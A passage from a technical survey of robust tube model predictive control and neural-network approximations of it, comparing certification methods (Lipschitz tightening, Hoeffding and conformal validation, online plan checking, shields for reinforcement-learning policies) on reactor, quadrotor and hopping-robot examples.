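This is a growing tube for a nonlinear system, and its recursive feasibility again follows from shifting the previous plan and correcting it for the latest error. Only this proof uses the feedback. In operation, the MPC replans from the measured state and applies the first planned input, so the network has a single function of the state to imitate.

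The test system is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, concentration and temperature. A coolant flow between 0 and 2 has to hold it at an unstable operating point. Hertneck and colleagues set η = 0.0051, about 0.26% of the coolant range. With their values of ρ = 0.9913 and ε = 0.0022, the limits shrink by 27% at the end of the 180-step horizon. The tightening grows roughly in proportion to η, so an action error of about 0.019, still below 1% of the range, would shrink the limits to nothing at the end of the horizon. Such small errors have a large effect because the guaranteed contraction is only 0.4% per step.

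The contraction premise was verified numerically, on a grid of points within the limits. But it only has to hold while two trajectories are close together, and engineers can derive it from the linearised model if the dynamics are well behaved.

### Tightening without feedback

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do without incremental stabilizability. They use only Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, L_u for the input and L_x for the state. An action error of at most η acts like a disturbance w with

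‖w‖ ≤ L_u η,

and the planned state n steps ahead has to stay away from its limits by

r_n = L_u η (L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1).

The set W_n that they subtract from the limits is the ball with this radius.

In the scalar system x+ = 1.2x + u, L_x is 1.2 and L_u is 1. For action errors up to 0.1, r_n reaches 2.6 at step 10, the same figure as for replaying the planned inputs. With the feedback gain of −0.7 the gap halves at each step, so √ρ = 0.5, and the contraction formula gives 0.1(1 − 0.5^n)/0.5, which stays below 0.2 for any horizon. If the state has to stay within ±1, the largest action errors that leave the plan any room are:

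| Steps ahead | Without feedback | With contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0054 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 0.50 |

An input limit of ±1 would lower the last column to about 0.42, because the feedback needs part of the input.

Both controllers compute a new plan from each measured state, so the real system gets feedback under either design. After an error, the proof by Alsmeier and colleagues continues the old plan's inputs unchanged, so the error can grow, whereas the proof by Hertneck and colleagues corrects the error.

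This matters more with a longer horizon. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier scheme by Pin and colleagues, which also tightens with Lipschitz constants, would tolerate an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on their reactor, which no network could achieve. Alsmeier and colleagues avoid the problem by planning only 10 steps ahead on a different reactor, whose state variables are four concentrations. There L_x = 1.11 and L_u = 0.05, and each concentration must stay between 0.05 and 0.45. They set η (which they write as ε) to 0.05, or 10% of the input range, and allow for a further disturbance of 0.001. Nine steps ahead, the limits move inwards by 0.05 on each side, which removes a quarter of the range. With the same constants, a horizon of more than 20 steps would leave no permitted state.

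Alsmeier and colleagues' second example, a drone moving vertically, has a horizon of 30 steps and tolerates thrust errors of 3 newtons in a 60-newton range. Near the end of the plan, the tightening removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. They acknowledge that an ancillary feedback could slow the growth of the tightening if it makes the error contract.

### Testing the network on sampled trajectories

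η has to be fixed before training, because the MPC that generates the training data depends on it. Whether the network meets η is only known afterwards. Hertneck and colleagues trained a network with about 100 hidden neurons on 1.6 million states, then tested it. They drew starting states at random and simulated the network from each one until the system reached the terminal set, where the terminal controller can take over. They also solved the MPC problem at every state along the way. A trajectory passed if the network stayed within η of the MPC throughout.

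*Hoeffding's inequality* turns the share of passes into a guarantee. If a share μ̃ of p independent trajectories passes, and μ is the true probability of a pass, then

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ m) ≤ 2 exp(−2pm²).

For a margin m of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.01, which requires p = ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 trajectories. Halving the margin quadruples this number to about 106,000. Keeping the original margin and raising the confidence to 99.99% less than doubles the 26,500. The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

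Hertneck and colleagues wanted a pass probability of at least 99%, with 99% confidence. If they had tested 26,500 trajectories, all of them would have had to pass. They tested 34,980, and 99.87% passed, which was just enough to meet the 99% target after subtracting the margin of 0.0087. The procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer. The finished network computes an action in 3 milliseconds, while the MPC implementation needed 0.71 seconds, too slow for the reactor's time step of 0.1 seconds.

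About 45 trajectories failed the test, so the network does not satisfy the first premise at every state. The guarantee covers at least 99% of starting states when they are drawn uniformly from those where the MPC has a solution. If a plant usually starts in one small part of that region, the guarantee could cover a much smaller share of its starts.

The procedure also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance. The algorithm instead keeps adding trajectories until the test succeeds or reaches a maximum. This makes no practical difference here, because the inequality is very conservative when almost every trajectory passes. A network that failed from 1% of starting states would have produced about 350 failures, rather than the 45 observed. An exact binomial calculation on the same data puts the pass probability above 99.8%. For the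 original target, the exact calculation would have required only 459 trajectories if all had passed.

A more serious objection is that this test makes the tube almost unnecessary. Anyone who simulates thousands of trajectories can check directly whether each one violates the limits, and the same inequality then bounds the probability of a violation. This check is also more lenient, since a trajectory can exceed η and still be safe. Karg and colleagues (2021) use a similar statistical approach to validate the safety of learned controllers. The robust design still makes a learned imitation likely to pass, because small action errors don't push it over a limit. The tube is more useful when the bound on the action error holds at every state, including states that no simulation visited.

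### Covering the state space with training data

Alsmeier and colleagues aim for such a bound. Take any state x and the nearest training state x*, at a distance of at most δ. Three things can separate the network's action at x from the MPC's:

- the MPC's action may change between x and x*, by at most L_MPC δ;
- the network's action may change as well, by at most L_NN δ;
- the network may be wrong at x* itself, by at most the training error ε_D.

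Here L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the two policies. The action error is at most η if the sum of these terms is, so the training states have to be dense enough that

δ ≤ (η − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

For the four-state reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC at 3.15 and kept L_NN below 3.5 by adjusting the network's weights during training. With ε_D = 0.01 and η = 0.05, δ is 0.0060. At this spacing, they needed 6,417,883 training states to cover the region where the MPC has a solution. The trained network's error on these states was at most 0.0014, within the allowed 0.01.

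They then simulated the network under disturbances from 100 new starting states, for 160 steps each. No trajectory violated a limit. The largest action error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of η, so the MPC had reserved far more room than this network seems to need. The network was also about 35 times faster than the MPC on average.

The bound is deterministic, but some of its inputs are not proven. L_NN is calculated from the network's weights, so it is reliable. L_MPC is estimated from finite differences at 10,000 states, and the MPC's action could change faster between them. The small training error gives some protection, because with 0.0014 in place of 0.01 the bound still holds if the true L_MPC is as high as 4.6. The region of workable starting states and the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics are also numerical estimates.

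The MPC's action may also jump, because a nonlinear MPC problem can have several solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the best one can switch abruptly from one state to the next. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore require the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC's policy as x. Dense coverage alone doesn't ensure this, and they state that their result depends on this condition. A large jump between two well-sampled regions would show up in training, because a network with a limited Lipschitz constant can't match both sides. Given the training error achieved in the reactor example, the MPC's actions at neighbouring samples whose balls overlap can differ by no more than about 0.045. But training wouldn't reveal a region thin enough to fit between the samples.

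States exactly on the border between two regions need separate treatment. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these borders have zero volume and that random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the system. The probability that the system lands on a border is then zero, so the guarantee holds *almost surely*.

Coverage becomes impractical as the number of state variables n grows, because the number of samples for a region of width R grows like (R/δ)^n. The reactor has four state variables, and its 6.4 million samples correspond to about 50 per variable. At the same density, eight state variables would need about 4 × 10¹³ samples. Solving the MPC for all of them at the reactor's average of 21 milliseconds would take 27,000 years on one processor core, compared with 37 hours for four state variables. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples by 16 for four state variables and by 256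 for eight. More training data does not slow the finished network, so all of the extra computation happens before deployment.

### Checking every plan online

*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for an error bound. The network outputs the whole sequence of planned inputs rather than only the first. At every step, the controller simulates this plan on the model and checks that it respects the limits and ends in the terminal set. It also keeps the shifted previous plan as a fallback, which it uses if the network's plan fails the check or has a worse objective value.

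The proof uses the shifted-plan argument from ordinary MPC. If the first plan is safe, the controller always has a safe plan to apply, however bad the network is. A poor network only makes the controller rely on old plans more often.

Hose and colleagues tested this on a two-state reactor and on a quadcopter with ten state variables flying near a wall:

| System | Safe runs, network alone | Safe runs, with check | Steps that used the fallback |
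|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 99.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter | 84.8% | 100% | 8.2% |

In 99.9% of the reactor's frequent fallbacks, the network's plan failed to improve on the old plan's objective value, so these fallbacks had little to do with safety. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the fallbacks involved a violated state limit. In one run with the network alone, the plans were valid for the first 0.6 seconds, and the quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds after the first invalid plan. With the checked version, it avoided the wall.

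The quadcopter also shows how hard it is to bound the action error of a larger system. Hose and colleagues designed its MPC to tolerate input errors of up to 0.005, then trained a network with about a million parameters on 9.6 million states, which took 4,100 processor-core hours to generate. This is about five samples per state variable, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues needed 50. The network gave a valid plan from only 72% of new test states. A network within 0.005 of the MPC would always have given one, so this network exceeded the bound in more than a quarter of the tests.

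The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it checks | Starting states covered | Effect of more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Action error along simulated trajectories | At least 99%, with 99% confidence | Same number of test trajectories |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Training error on a dense set of states | All in the sampled region, if the constants and regions are right | Exponentially more training states |
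| Hose and colleagues | Each plan, during operation | All that begin with a safe plan | More rejected plans if the network is less accurate |

The online check requires one forward simulation per step. Running the network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds for the quadcopter, about four orders of magnitude faster than solving the MPC problem. This speed makes the online check the most practical of the three for large systems with a good model.

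### When the model is wrong

Hertneck et al. and Hose et al. both assume that the model is exact. If it isn't, a plan can pass the online check and still violate a limit on the real machine. The sampled trajectories are also less informative, because the real system visits states that the simulations didn't, and the network's error in those states is unknown.

The usual remedy is to use one bound for the network's errors and all other disturbances combined. Alsmeier and colleagues obtain it by adding a disturbance bound to L_u η. The total for their four-state reactor is 0.0035, of which 0.0025 is reserved for the network's errors and 0.001 for everything else. The errors they observed would have used less than 2% of the network's share. A tighter proof of the network's accuracy would therefore leave much more of the total for model errors.

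Observation errors count against the same budget. If the observation is off by 0.001, a network with Lipschitz constant 3.5 changes its action by at most 0.0035. This certificate covers a single step, but it contributes to a bound on the whole trajectory because the dynamics model and the robust MPC together limit how errors accumulate across steps.

Later work extends the statistical method to inexact models. Alsmeier and colleagues describe a version that validates the action error and the model mismatch together, which is less cautious than bounding each separately. Nubert and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a real robot arm. The budget still requires a trustworthy bound on the model error, and the network's training data doesn't provide one if it all comes from the same model.

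### Choosing training states from the tube

A tube can also improve training. An imitator trained only on undisturbed demonstrations has no examples of recovering when wind pushes it off course. The common remedies require many demonstrations. *Dataset aggregation* (DAgger) lets the partly trained network control the system and records what the expert would have done in the states the system reaches. *Domain randomisation* applies random disturbances while the expert demonstrates the task.

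Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, use the tube to choose extra training states, since it describes where disturbances can take the system. They run a tube MPC once, without disturbances, and place a box that approximates the tube's cross-section around each planned state. They take the extra states from these boxes and compute the matching actions with the ancillary feedback, which avoids solving another optimisation problem. For their quadrotor model with eight state variables, the centres of the box's faces give 16 extra states per time step, and its corners give 256.

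In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly a seven-second figure of eight in wind that pushed with 25% to 30% of its weight. Success meant never violating a state limit. The figures below are for networks trained on enough demonstrations for their performance to level off:

| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations to first reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0% | Never |
| DAgger | 97.6% | Never |
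| Plain imitation with random disturbances | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger with random disturbances | 99.1% | 20 |
| Plain imitation with states from the tube (face centres) | 99.9% | 1 |

When Tagliabue and How drew the extra states from a region only 5% as wide as the tube, success fell to 53.5% with plain imitation and 83.3% with DAgger. Sampling the tube reduced training time less than it reduced the number of demonstrations. Training took 3.8 seconds, compared with 10.8 for DAgger with random disturbances. Sampling all 256 corners took 114 seconds and worked no better in practice than sampling the face centres.

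The policies also worked on a real quadrotor. A network trained on a single simulated demonstration flew a figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres per second while leaf blowers pushed it off course. In longer comparison flights, the quadrotor faced winds of up to 10 metres per second, carried a hanging load of 250 grams or had a board attached to increase its drag. The network and the tube MPC it imitated stayed within their position limits, but ordinary MPC violated them when load and wind acted together. A network trained with DAgger and random disturbances did about as well, but needed 10 to 20 demonstrations. The tube MPC kept a margin from the limits, which made its tracking less accurate. On an undisturbed circular flight, its average horizontal error was 27 centimetres, compared with 15 for ordinary MPC.

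For a flip, which needs a nonlinear model, Tagliabue and How replace the ancillary controller near the demonstration with a linear approximation. A real quadrotor performed the flip with a network trained in under 100 seconds on two demonstrations. In simulation, one demonstration was enough for full success, whereas DAgger with random disturbances needed about 60 demonstrations without wind and more than 100 with wind.

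None of this gives the network a formal guarantee. Training minimises the average squared action error on sampled states, while a tube proof needs a bound on the largest error over all states in the tube. The expert's guarantee is also incomplete, because Tagliabue and How estimate the tube from random simulations and rely on a long planning horizon in place of a terminal set. Their flights are evidence that the policies tolerate the disturbances in those tests, but they don't prove that the quadrotor will always stay in the tube.

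For a single trajectory, an engineer might be able to close part of this gap. Within each of the figure of eight's 70 boxes, the ancillary feedback is a linear function of the state plus a constant, and the smaller network has 64 hidden neurons with piecewise linear responses. A mixed-integer linear programme could therefore compute the largest difference between the network's action and the feedback's over each box. If that difference never exceeded η, and the engineer had computed the tube with the wind and an action error of η in the disturbance set, the network would provably keep the state in the linear model's tube. The proof would cover one manoeuvre, as a funnel does, and would hold only if the disturbance set were large enough to include the wind and the linear model's error.

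## Disturbance bounds and tubes estimated from data

Tube guarantees assume that the disturbance always stays in a known set W, but engineers often have only measurements from which to estimate that set. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 disturbances, drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and uses the largest as the bound. The next disturbance has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it, but the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 does is 50%, because the largest of all 2,000 draws is equally likely to fall in either half. A safety margin helps, but choosing its size requires an assumption about disturbances larger than any in the data. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since measurements from a week of calm weather are of little use for bounding the disturbances in a storm.

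Some engineers estimate a model and a bound on its error, then compute a tube from both. Others learn the tube's width directly from recorded trajectories.

### Turning a model error into a disturbance set

If f̂ is the estimated model, the real system obeys

x+ = f̂(x, u) + [f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)] + w.

The term in brackets is the model error, and the disturbance set must contain the sum of this error and w. At states and inputs in the data, the engineer can measure this sum as the difference between prediction and outcome. Everywhere else, the engineer needs a bound on how fast the model error can change with the state and input.

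Razani (2026), in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, derives such a bound for noise-free data:

model error ≤ ρ + Lϱ.

Here ρ is the largest error on the training data, ϱ is the largest distance from any point of the operating region to the nearest training point, and L limits how fast the model error changes. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound a network's action error between training states.

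The test system is a simulated pair of chaotic oscillators with four state variables each. One oscillator has to follow the other, using two inputs limited to ±1,100. Razani fits polynomials to 1,500 samples covering 15 seconds, with a method that sets small coefficients to zero. The fit recovers all eleven nonzero coefficients to within 0.0001, and Razani puts the model error at no more than 0.0018. A change of coordinates then makes the tracking error linear, so standard tube MPC applies. The change multiplies the model error by at most 1.46 if the inputs stay within their limits. Without that assumption, the error bound in the new coordinates is 0.29.

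The figure of 0.0018 can't come from the formula, though. The training inputs never exceed 10 in magnitude, so the corners of the input range are more than 1,500 away from any training point. L is at least 548, because the proof adds the rates of change of the true and estimated dynamics, and each reaches 274. The formula therefore gives a bound of more than 800,000. Razani instead compares the estimated coefficients with the true ones and checks the result against the errors along the controlled run. This is valid for a benchmark with known equations, but an engineer with an unknown system doesn't know the true coefficients and needs the bound before the run.

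The model error also had little effect on the final tube. Most of the disturbance set came from an assumed external disturbance of up to 5 on each input and an allowance for changes between control updates. With an allowance of 2, the disturbance exceeded its assumed bound soon after the controller started, and the error left the tube in 5 of 20,000 steps on one channel and 4 on the other. Razani raised the allowance to 11, which removed the violations. This made the bounds on the two channels 21 and 13.5, with the model error accounting for less than 1.4% of the larger one. The larger bound is still slightly below the disturbance of 21.1 that Razani measured with the smaller allowance. The disturbance set thus fits one simulated run but isn't guaranteed to cover others.

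### A model error bound from noisy data

Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, allow noise in the data. They consider a linear system x+ = Ax + Bu + w with unknown A and B, and estimate both matrices by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true matrices lie within a radius ε of the estimates at all steps after an initial data-collection phase. The radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of samples. The bound is *non-asymptotic*, meaning that it gives a radius for a finite number of samples.

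The model error is then at most ε(|x| + |u|). In the scalar system, suppose the estimates are 1.2 and 1, the state and input stay within ±1, and ε is 0.05. The model error can reach 0.1, which doubles the disturbance bound and increases the tube's half-width from 0.2 to 0.4. Four times as much data would halve ε and reduce the half-width to 0.3, and sixteen times as much would reduce it to 0.25.

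Lei and colleagues use a homothetic tube because the model error depends on the plan. They also intersect each new set of possible models with the previous one, so the set never grows and the shifted old plan remains valid. To keep the data informative, the controller adds a small random input at every step, which the tube must also cover.

The method estimates A and B but still assumes a known bound on w. It also assumes that w has zero mean and is independent from step to step, which excludes a steady wind. A single feedback gain has to stabilise every model in the initial set. The formula for ε contains the size of the true matrices, so the engineer also needs a bound on their size.

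In a simulation with two state variables, the trajectory stays inside the tube and meets all limits. But Lei and colleagues don't report ε, and their settings suggest it would be too large. The only sample count they list is 200. With that many samples, the first of the two terms in their formula alone is at least 0.59, because the disturbance moves the first state variable by no more than 0.1 per step, which makes the data less informative. The entries of B are 0 and 0.5, so a set this wide around accurate estimates would include models in which the input has no effect, and no feedback can stabilise those models because the system is unstable. The first term falls below 0.05 only after about 31,000 samples. The theorem may be useful with that much data, but the simulation doesn't demonstrate its guarantee.

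### Learning the tube from trajectories

The other approach treats the system and its controller as a black box. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, train a neural network to predict the tube's next width from its current width, the planned state and input, and the time. Because the real error should rarely exceed the predicted width, the network needs a special training objective.

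*Quantile regression* provides one. If the network predicts width r and the real error is y, the loss is

α(y − r) if y > r, and (1 − α)(r − y) otherwise.

With α = 0.95, the loss for a width that is too small is 19 times the loss for one that is too large by the same amount. A small increase in width reduces the loss at a rate of α when the error is outside the tube and increases it at a rate of 1 − α when the error is inside. These effects balance at the best width, so α(1 − p) = (1 − α)p, where p is the probability that the error is inside, and therefore p = α.

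Fan and colleagues test three versions on a simulated system with six state variables, using about 100 episodes of 100 steps with random commands. A tube centred on the plan is wide, but learning the average tracking error and centring the tube on the plan plus that error makes it narrower. These two versions use a hand-designed proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which corrects errors in position and velocity.

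In the third version, networks learn both the model and the tracking policy, which predicts the input needed to reach the next planned state. Without a good tracking controller, the tube widens over time, but the planner still gets through narrow passages because it replans from the measured state at every step. Learning a tube therefore doesn't remove the need for a feedback loop that shrinks errors. Fan and colleagues also apply the second version to a simulated quadrotor with a hand-designed tracking controller, but they ran no hardware tests.

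Their theorem states that the planning problem stays solvable at all later steps and that the limits hold at each step with probability α. The proof shifts the old plan, which works only if the next error lies within the predicted width. This happens with probability α, so the proof doesn't guarantee a solution at every later step.

The learned 95% bounds were also slightly narrower than bounds calculated from worst-case noise, because random training data rarely contain a worst-case sequence. In the scalar system, if the disturbances are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, a tube with a half-width of about 0.15 contains the error 99% of the time, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 takes the error out of this tube by the third step and keeps it outside.

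### Dynamic Tube MPC on a hopping robot

*Dynamic Tube MPC* (Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) applies quantile regression with far more data. The robot, ARCHER, hops on one leg and steers with three flywheels. Its full model has 16 state variables, but the planner treats the robot as a point that moves at a chosen velocity in the plane, so the tube has to cover everything the point model leaves out.

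The low-level controller is again hand-designed. A *Raibert heuristic*, a simple formula, sets the robot's desired tilt from its position error, velocity and planned velocity, and a PD controller tracks that tilt. The experiments therefore don't test the method on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although the training procedure doesn't require a formula for the controller.

Compton and colleagues simulated 8,192 robots in parallel and collected 409,600 trajectories of 20 seconds each, or 95 days of hopping. They randomised the robot's centre of mass within 5 millimetres, along with its stiffness, damping and inertia, because these can differ on the real machine. The network predicts the tube's width for the next 2.5 seconds from the plan and the last 2.5 seconds of tracking errors.

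The error history matters because a single measurement can't show whether an error of 10 centimetres is growing or shrinking. To compare history lengths, Compton and colleagues measured the average gap between the tube's width and the real error, counting only the steps where the tube contained the error. A longer history reduced this gap, with little improvement beyond about 25 steps. On held-out data, every network's tube contained the error at least 90% of the time, as intended. The gap doesn't measure how far the error goes outside the tube, which matters more near an obstacle.

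In simulation, they compared the learned tube with fixed tubes at the same 90% level in a narrow passage:

| Tube | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 m/s | Never reaches the goal |
| Fixed | 0.04 m/s | About 40 s |
| Learned | 0.2 m/s | About 20 s |

The learned tube lets the planner move fast in open space and slow down between obstacles, where it needs a narrow tube. On the real robot, the planner ran ten times a second and behaved the same way in the two trials that Compton and colleagues plot. They don't report the number of trials or collisions, or how often the real error left the tube. The hardware results therefore show that the method works in real time, but they don't establish the tube's coverage.

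### Coverage at each step and over a whole run

A tube that contains the error 99% of the time can still fail on most runs. If violations were independent from step to step, the probability of staying inside throughout would be:

| Coverage at each step | Over 25 steps | Over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 78% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.995% | 99.9% | 99% |

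Violations are usually not independent, since an error outside the tube tends to stay outside for a while. With 99% coverage at each step, the violations can all fall in the same 1% of runs, which gives 99% coverage over whole runs, or they can be spread so that every run of 200 steps contains one. Coverage at each step is therefore a poor measure of a run's safety, and a guarantee has to cover whole trajectories.

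Leaving the tube doesn't always cause a collision. Compton and colleagues replan every 0.1 seconds, so the planner can often correct its course before a violation leads to one. But this makes the 90% figure a tuning parameter, and the actual collision risk has to be measured in tests.

One remedy is to train the network for higher coverage at each step. Dividing an allowed failure rate of 1% among 200 steps requires 99.995% coverage per step, which guarantees 99% over the run even if violations are correlated. But at that coverage, an error should exceed the bound only once in 20,000 steps, and Fan and colleagues trained on about 10,000. Their data would contain an average of 0.5 violations, far too few to learn from.

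### Conformal tubes

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns any predicted tube into one that contains a whole run with a stated probability of at least 1 − δ. The engineer freezes the network, planner and controller, then records n new runs. Each run's score is the largest ratio of real error to predicted width at any step, so a score of 1.3 means that the tube needed to be 30% wider to contain the whole run. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and multiplies the tube's width by the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

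The next run then stays inside the widened tube with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires only that the new run and the earlier ones be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy this. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. Errors within a run may be correlated in any way, because each run contributes only one score. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network leads to a wide tube.

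For 99% coverage, 99 runs are enough, and the factor is then the largest score. If each run lasts 20 seconds, as in ARCHER's simulations, this takes 33 minutes, which is feasible on real hardware. But the 99% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. There is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 97% with 99 runs, or below 98.4% with 1,000 runs.

Conformal calibration covers a stated share of runs, as do the sampled trajectories that Hertneck and colleagues used to validate a network. It doesn't cover every disturbance in a set, and its coverage can differ between situations. If 90% of runs are easy and stay in the tube 99.9% of the time, the difficult runs can leave it about 9% of the time while overall coverage is still 99%. The engineer can calibrate difficult runs separately, but each group then needs its own data.

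### Plans that exploit errors in the tube

Both quantile regression and conformal prediction assume the system will operate under the conditions that produced the data. This assumption fails when the training data come from random plans but the system later follows routes optimised by a planner. Compton and colleagues call this mismatch the main limitation of their work. They shaped their random plans to resemble the planner's, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

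An optimiser can make matters worse by favouring routes where the network underestimates the tube's width. Suppose a gap has room for a tube 25 centimetres wide, but every route through it needs 30. If the network wrongly predicts that the tube will fit for 1% of routes, independently of one another, and the planner considers 500 routes, the probability that at least one looks safe is 99.3%. The planner then picks a route that looks safe, so a network that is 99% accurate over all routes is still wrong about the one chosen.

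Fan and colleagues widen the tube where data are scarce. They train an additional output of the network to be close to zero on the training data and to grow for unfamiliar inputs, then multiply the tube's width by a factor that increases with this output. In their tests, this was particularly helpful when there were few training data. However, they set the strength of the effect by hand and assume that the output measures unfamiliarity correctly. They also cap the total width, and this cap is again a bound that the engineer has to know.

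Another remedy is to collect data from the planner. Fan and colleagues' algorithms add new data during operation and can retrain the network on it, while Compton and colleagues suggest solving planning problems during data collection. If the planner exploits a tube that is too narrow, the resulting errors appear in the training data. But the retrained network leads to different plans that may exploit different errors in the network, so the engineer has to repeat the process with no guarantee that it will converge.

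Conformal calibration has the same problem if the planner uses the widened tube, because the planner then produces different plans from those in the calibration runs. The engineer can avoid this by freezing the system with its widened tube and testing that version on new runs. If the test fails, any changed version needs another set of new runs.

When conditions in operation differ from those in calibration by a known amount, the guarantee weakens in proportion. If no kind of run is more than five times as likely in operation as in calibration, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of runs that never occurred in calibration, such as flights in wind that the simulator didn't include. For those, the engineer still needs a bound from physics or a deliberately large W.

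## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The proof for an MPC can also cover a policy trained to imitate it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such proof, because it doesn't copy a certified controller against which the engineer could measure its action error.

Such a policy often has no nominal trajectory either, because it maps the current state directly to an action without planning ahead. An engineer with a model can create one by simulating the policy without disturbances. In the scalar system this gives z+ = 1.2z + π(z), and the error then obeys

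e+ = 1.2e + π(z + e) − π(z) + w.

The policy itself now has to reduce the error. Without the disturbance, a small error shrinks only where the slope of π lies between −2.2 and −0.2. Wherever the policy holds the motor at its limit, the slope is zero and the error grows by a fifth at every step, as it does under replay. A high reward doesn't rule this out, because the reward measures results in the simulator, not whether nearby trajectories converge.

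Engineers supply the missing proof by adding a model-based layer that can override the policy, restricting the policy to choices already proven safe, or verifying the trained network together with a model of the system.

### A tube around every proposed action

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) places a tube MPC between the policy and the system. The policy proposes an action u, and a solver looks for a plan v0, …, v(N−1) that minimises ‖u − v0‖², the squared distance between u and the first planned input. The tube around the plan must stay within the limits and end in a terminal set. If u is safe, v0 equals u and the MPC leaves the action unchanged.

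Five small neural networks, trained on recorded data, each predict the next state and a covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty of that prediction. Each network's tube starts as a point at the measured state. At every later step, the computer passes the tube's current ellipsoid through the linearised closed loop and adds the new uncertainty. The same plan has to keep all five tubes within the limits, so disagreement between the networks makes the check stricter.

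If the solver finds no plan, the controller continues the last one it found, including its feedback. That plan ends in the terminal set, where a backup controller can take over. This is the shifted-plan argument again, and the RL policy plays no part in it. The argument assumes that:

- the backup controller keeps the system within its limits forever from every state in some safe set;
- the system starts in that set, which also contains the terminal set;
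- the disturbances are bounded;
- the five tubes capture the real trajectory.

The method of Gronauer and colleagues meets these assumptions only approximately. They estimate the safe set as the convex hull of all states at which the solver has found a plan, but the backup controller may fail at some states in that hull. Whether the solver finds a plan also depends on earlier estimates of the same set, so an error in one estimate can cause errors in later ones.

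The tubes may also be too narrow. In the paper's equations, each network's ellipsoid extends one standard deviation from its centre. Even if the network predicts the noise perfectly, its one-step ellipsoid contains the next state only 39% of the time with two state variables and 9% with four. The other four tubes may cover some of the remaining cases, but no calculation shows that they cover enough. The feedback matrix should make the error contract, but all its entries are set to 0.5 in all four test systems. Gronauer and colleagues expect tuning it for each system to reduce violations.

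The tests used simulated systems ranging from a pendulum with two state variables to a drone with twelve, with five training runs each. The method caused significantly fewer violations during training than other safe RL methods, but its final reward was slightly lower than the best of theirs. Adding a rough physical model whose parameters were off by 20% to each network reduced violations by about another factor of ten without lowering the reward. Violations then stayed at zero for the pendulum and near zero for the drone. The cart-pole was harder because its upright position is unstable, and the system quickly reached states that the controller couldn't yet stabilise.

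In most tasks, the solver failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but for a two-link arm it failed in up to 39%. Its computing time grows with the cube of the horizon. To keep the problem manageable, Gronauer and colleagues gave the prediction networks at most 20 neurons per hidden layer and constrained only two state variables. The RL policy can be much larger because the solver uses only its proposed action.

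### Returning to an invariant set

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the search for a plan with a simpler rule. The engineer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which that controller keeps the system indefinitely. Before each action, a computer predicts the states that would follow if the system took the policy's action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. If those states satisfy the limits and end in the invariant set, the system takes the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. Researchers call this kind of safety layer a *shield*.

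Suppose the scalar system has the limit |x| ≤ 1, the backup law u = −0.7x and the invariant set |x| ≤ 0.3. In the worst case, the backup law takes the state from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, so the state returns to the invariant set within three steps. At x = 0.5, the shield therefore accepts any input between −1.5 and 0.3. If it allowed one step for the return, it would accept only inputs between −0.9 and −0.3. A longer horizon gives the policy more freedom, but the shield then keeps the state only within ±1 and does not otherwise limit drift.

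Goodall and Belardinelli predict the states with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions are normal distributions that widen where data are scarce. If each check fails with probability at most ε, the probability of a violation over T steps is at most Tε. With ε = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000, the probability of no violation is at least 90%.

But the proof doesn't fully establish ε. The prediction ellipsoids use a quantile of the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is correct for a single linear limit at a single predicted step. Each check covers several limits over many steps, and the failure probabilities can add up. With eight limits and 100 predicted steps, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 could become 1 in 125, which would make the bound for a run of 200 checks meaningless.

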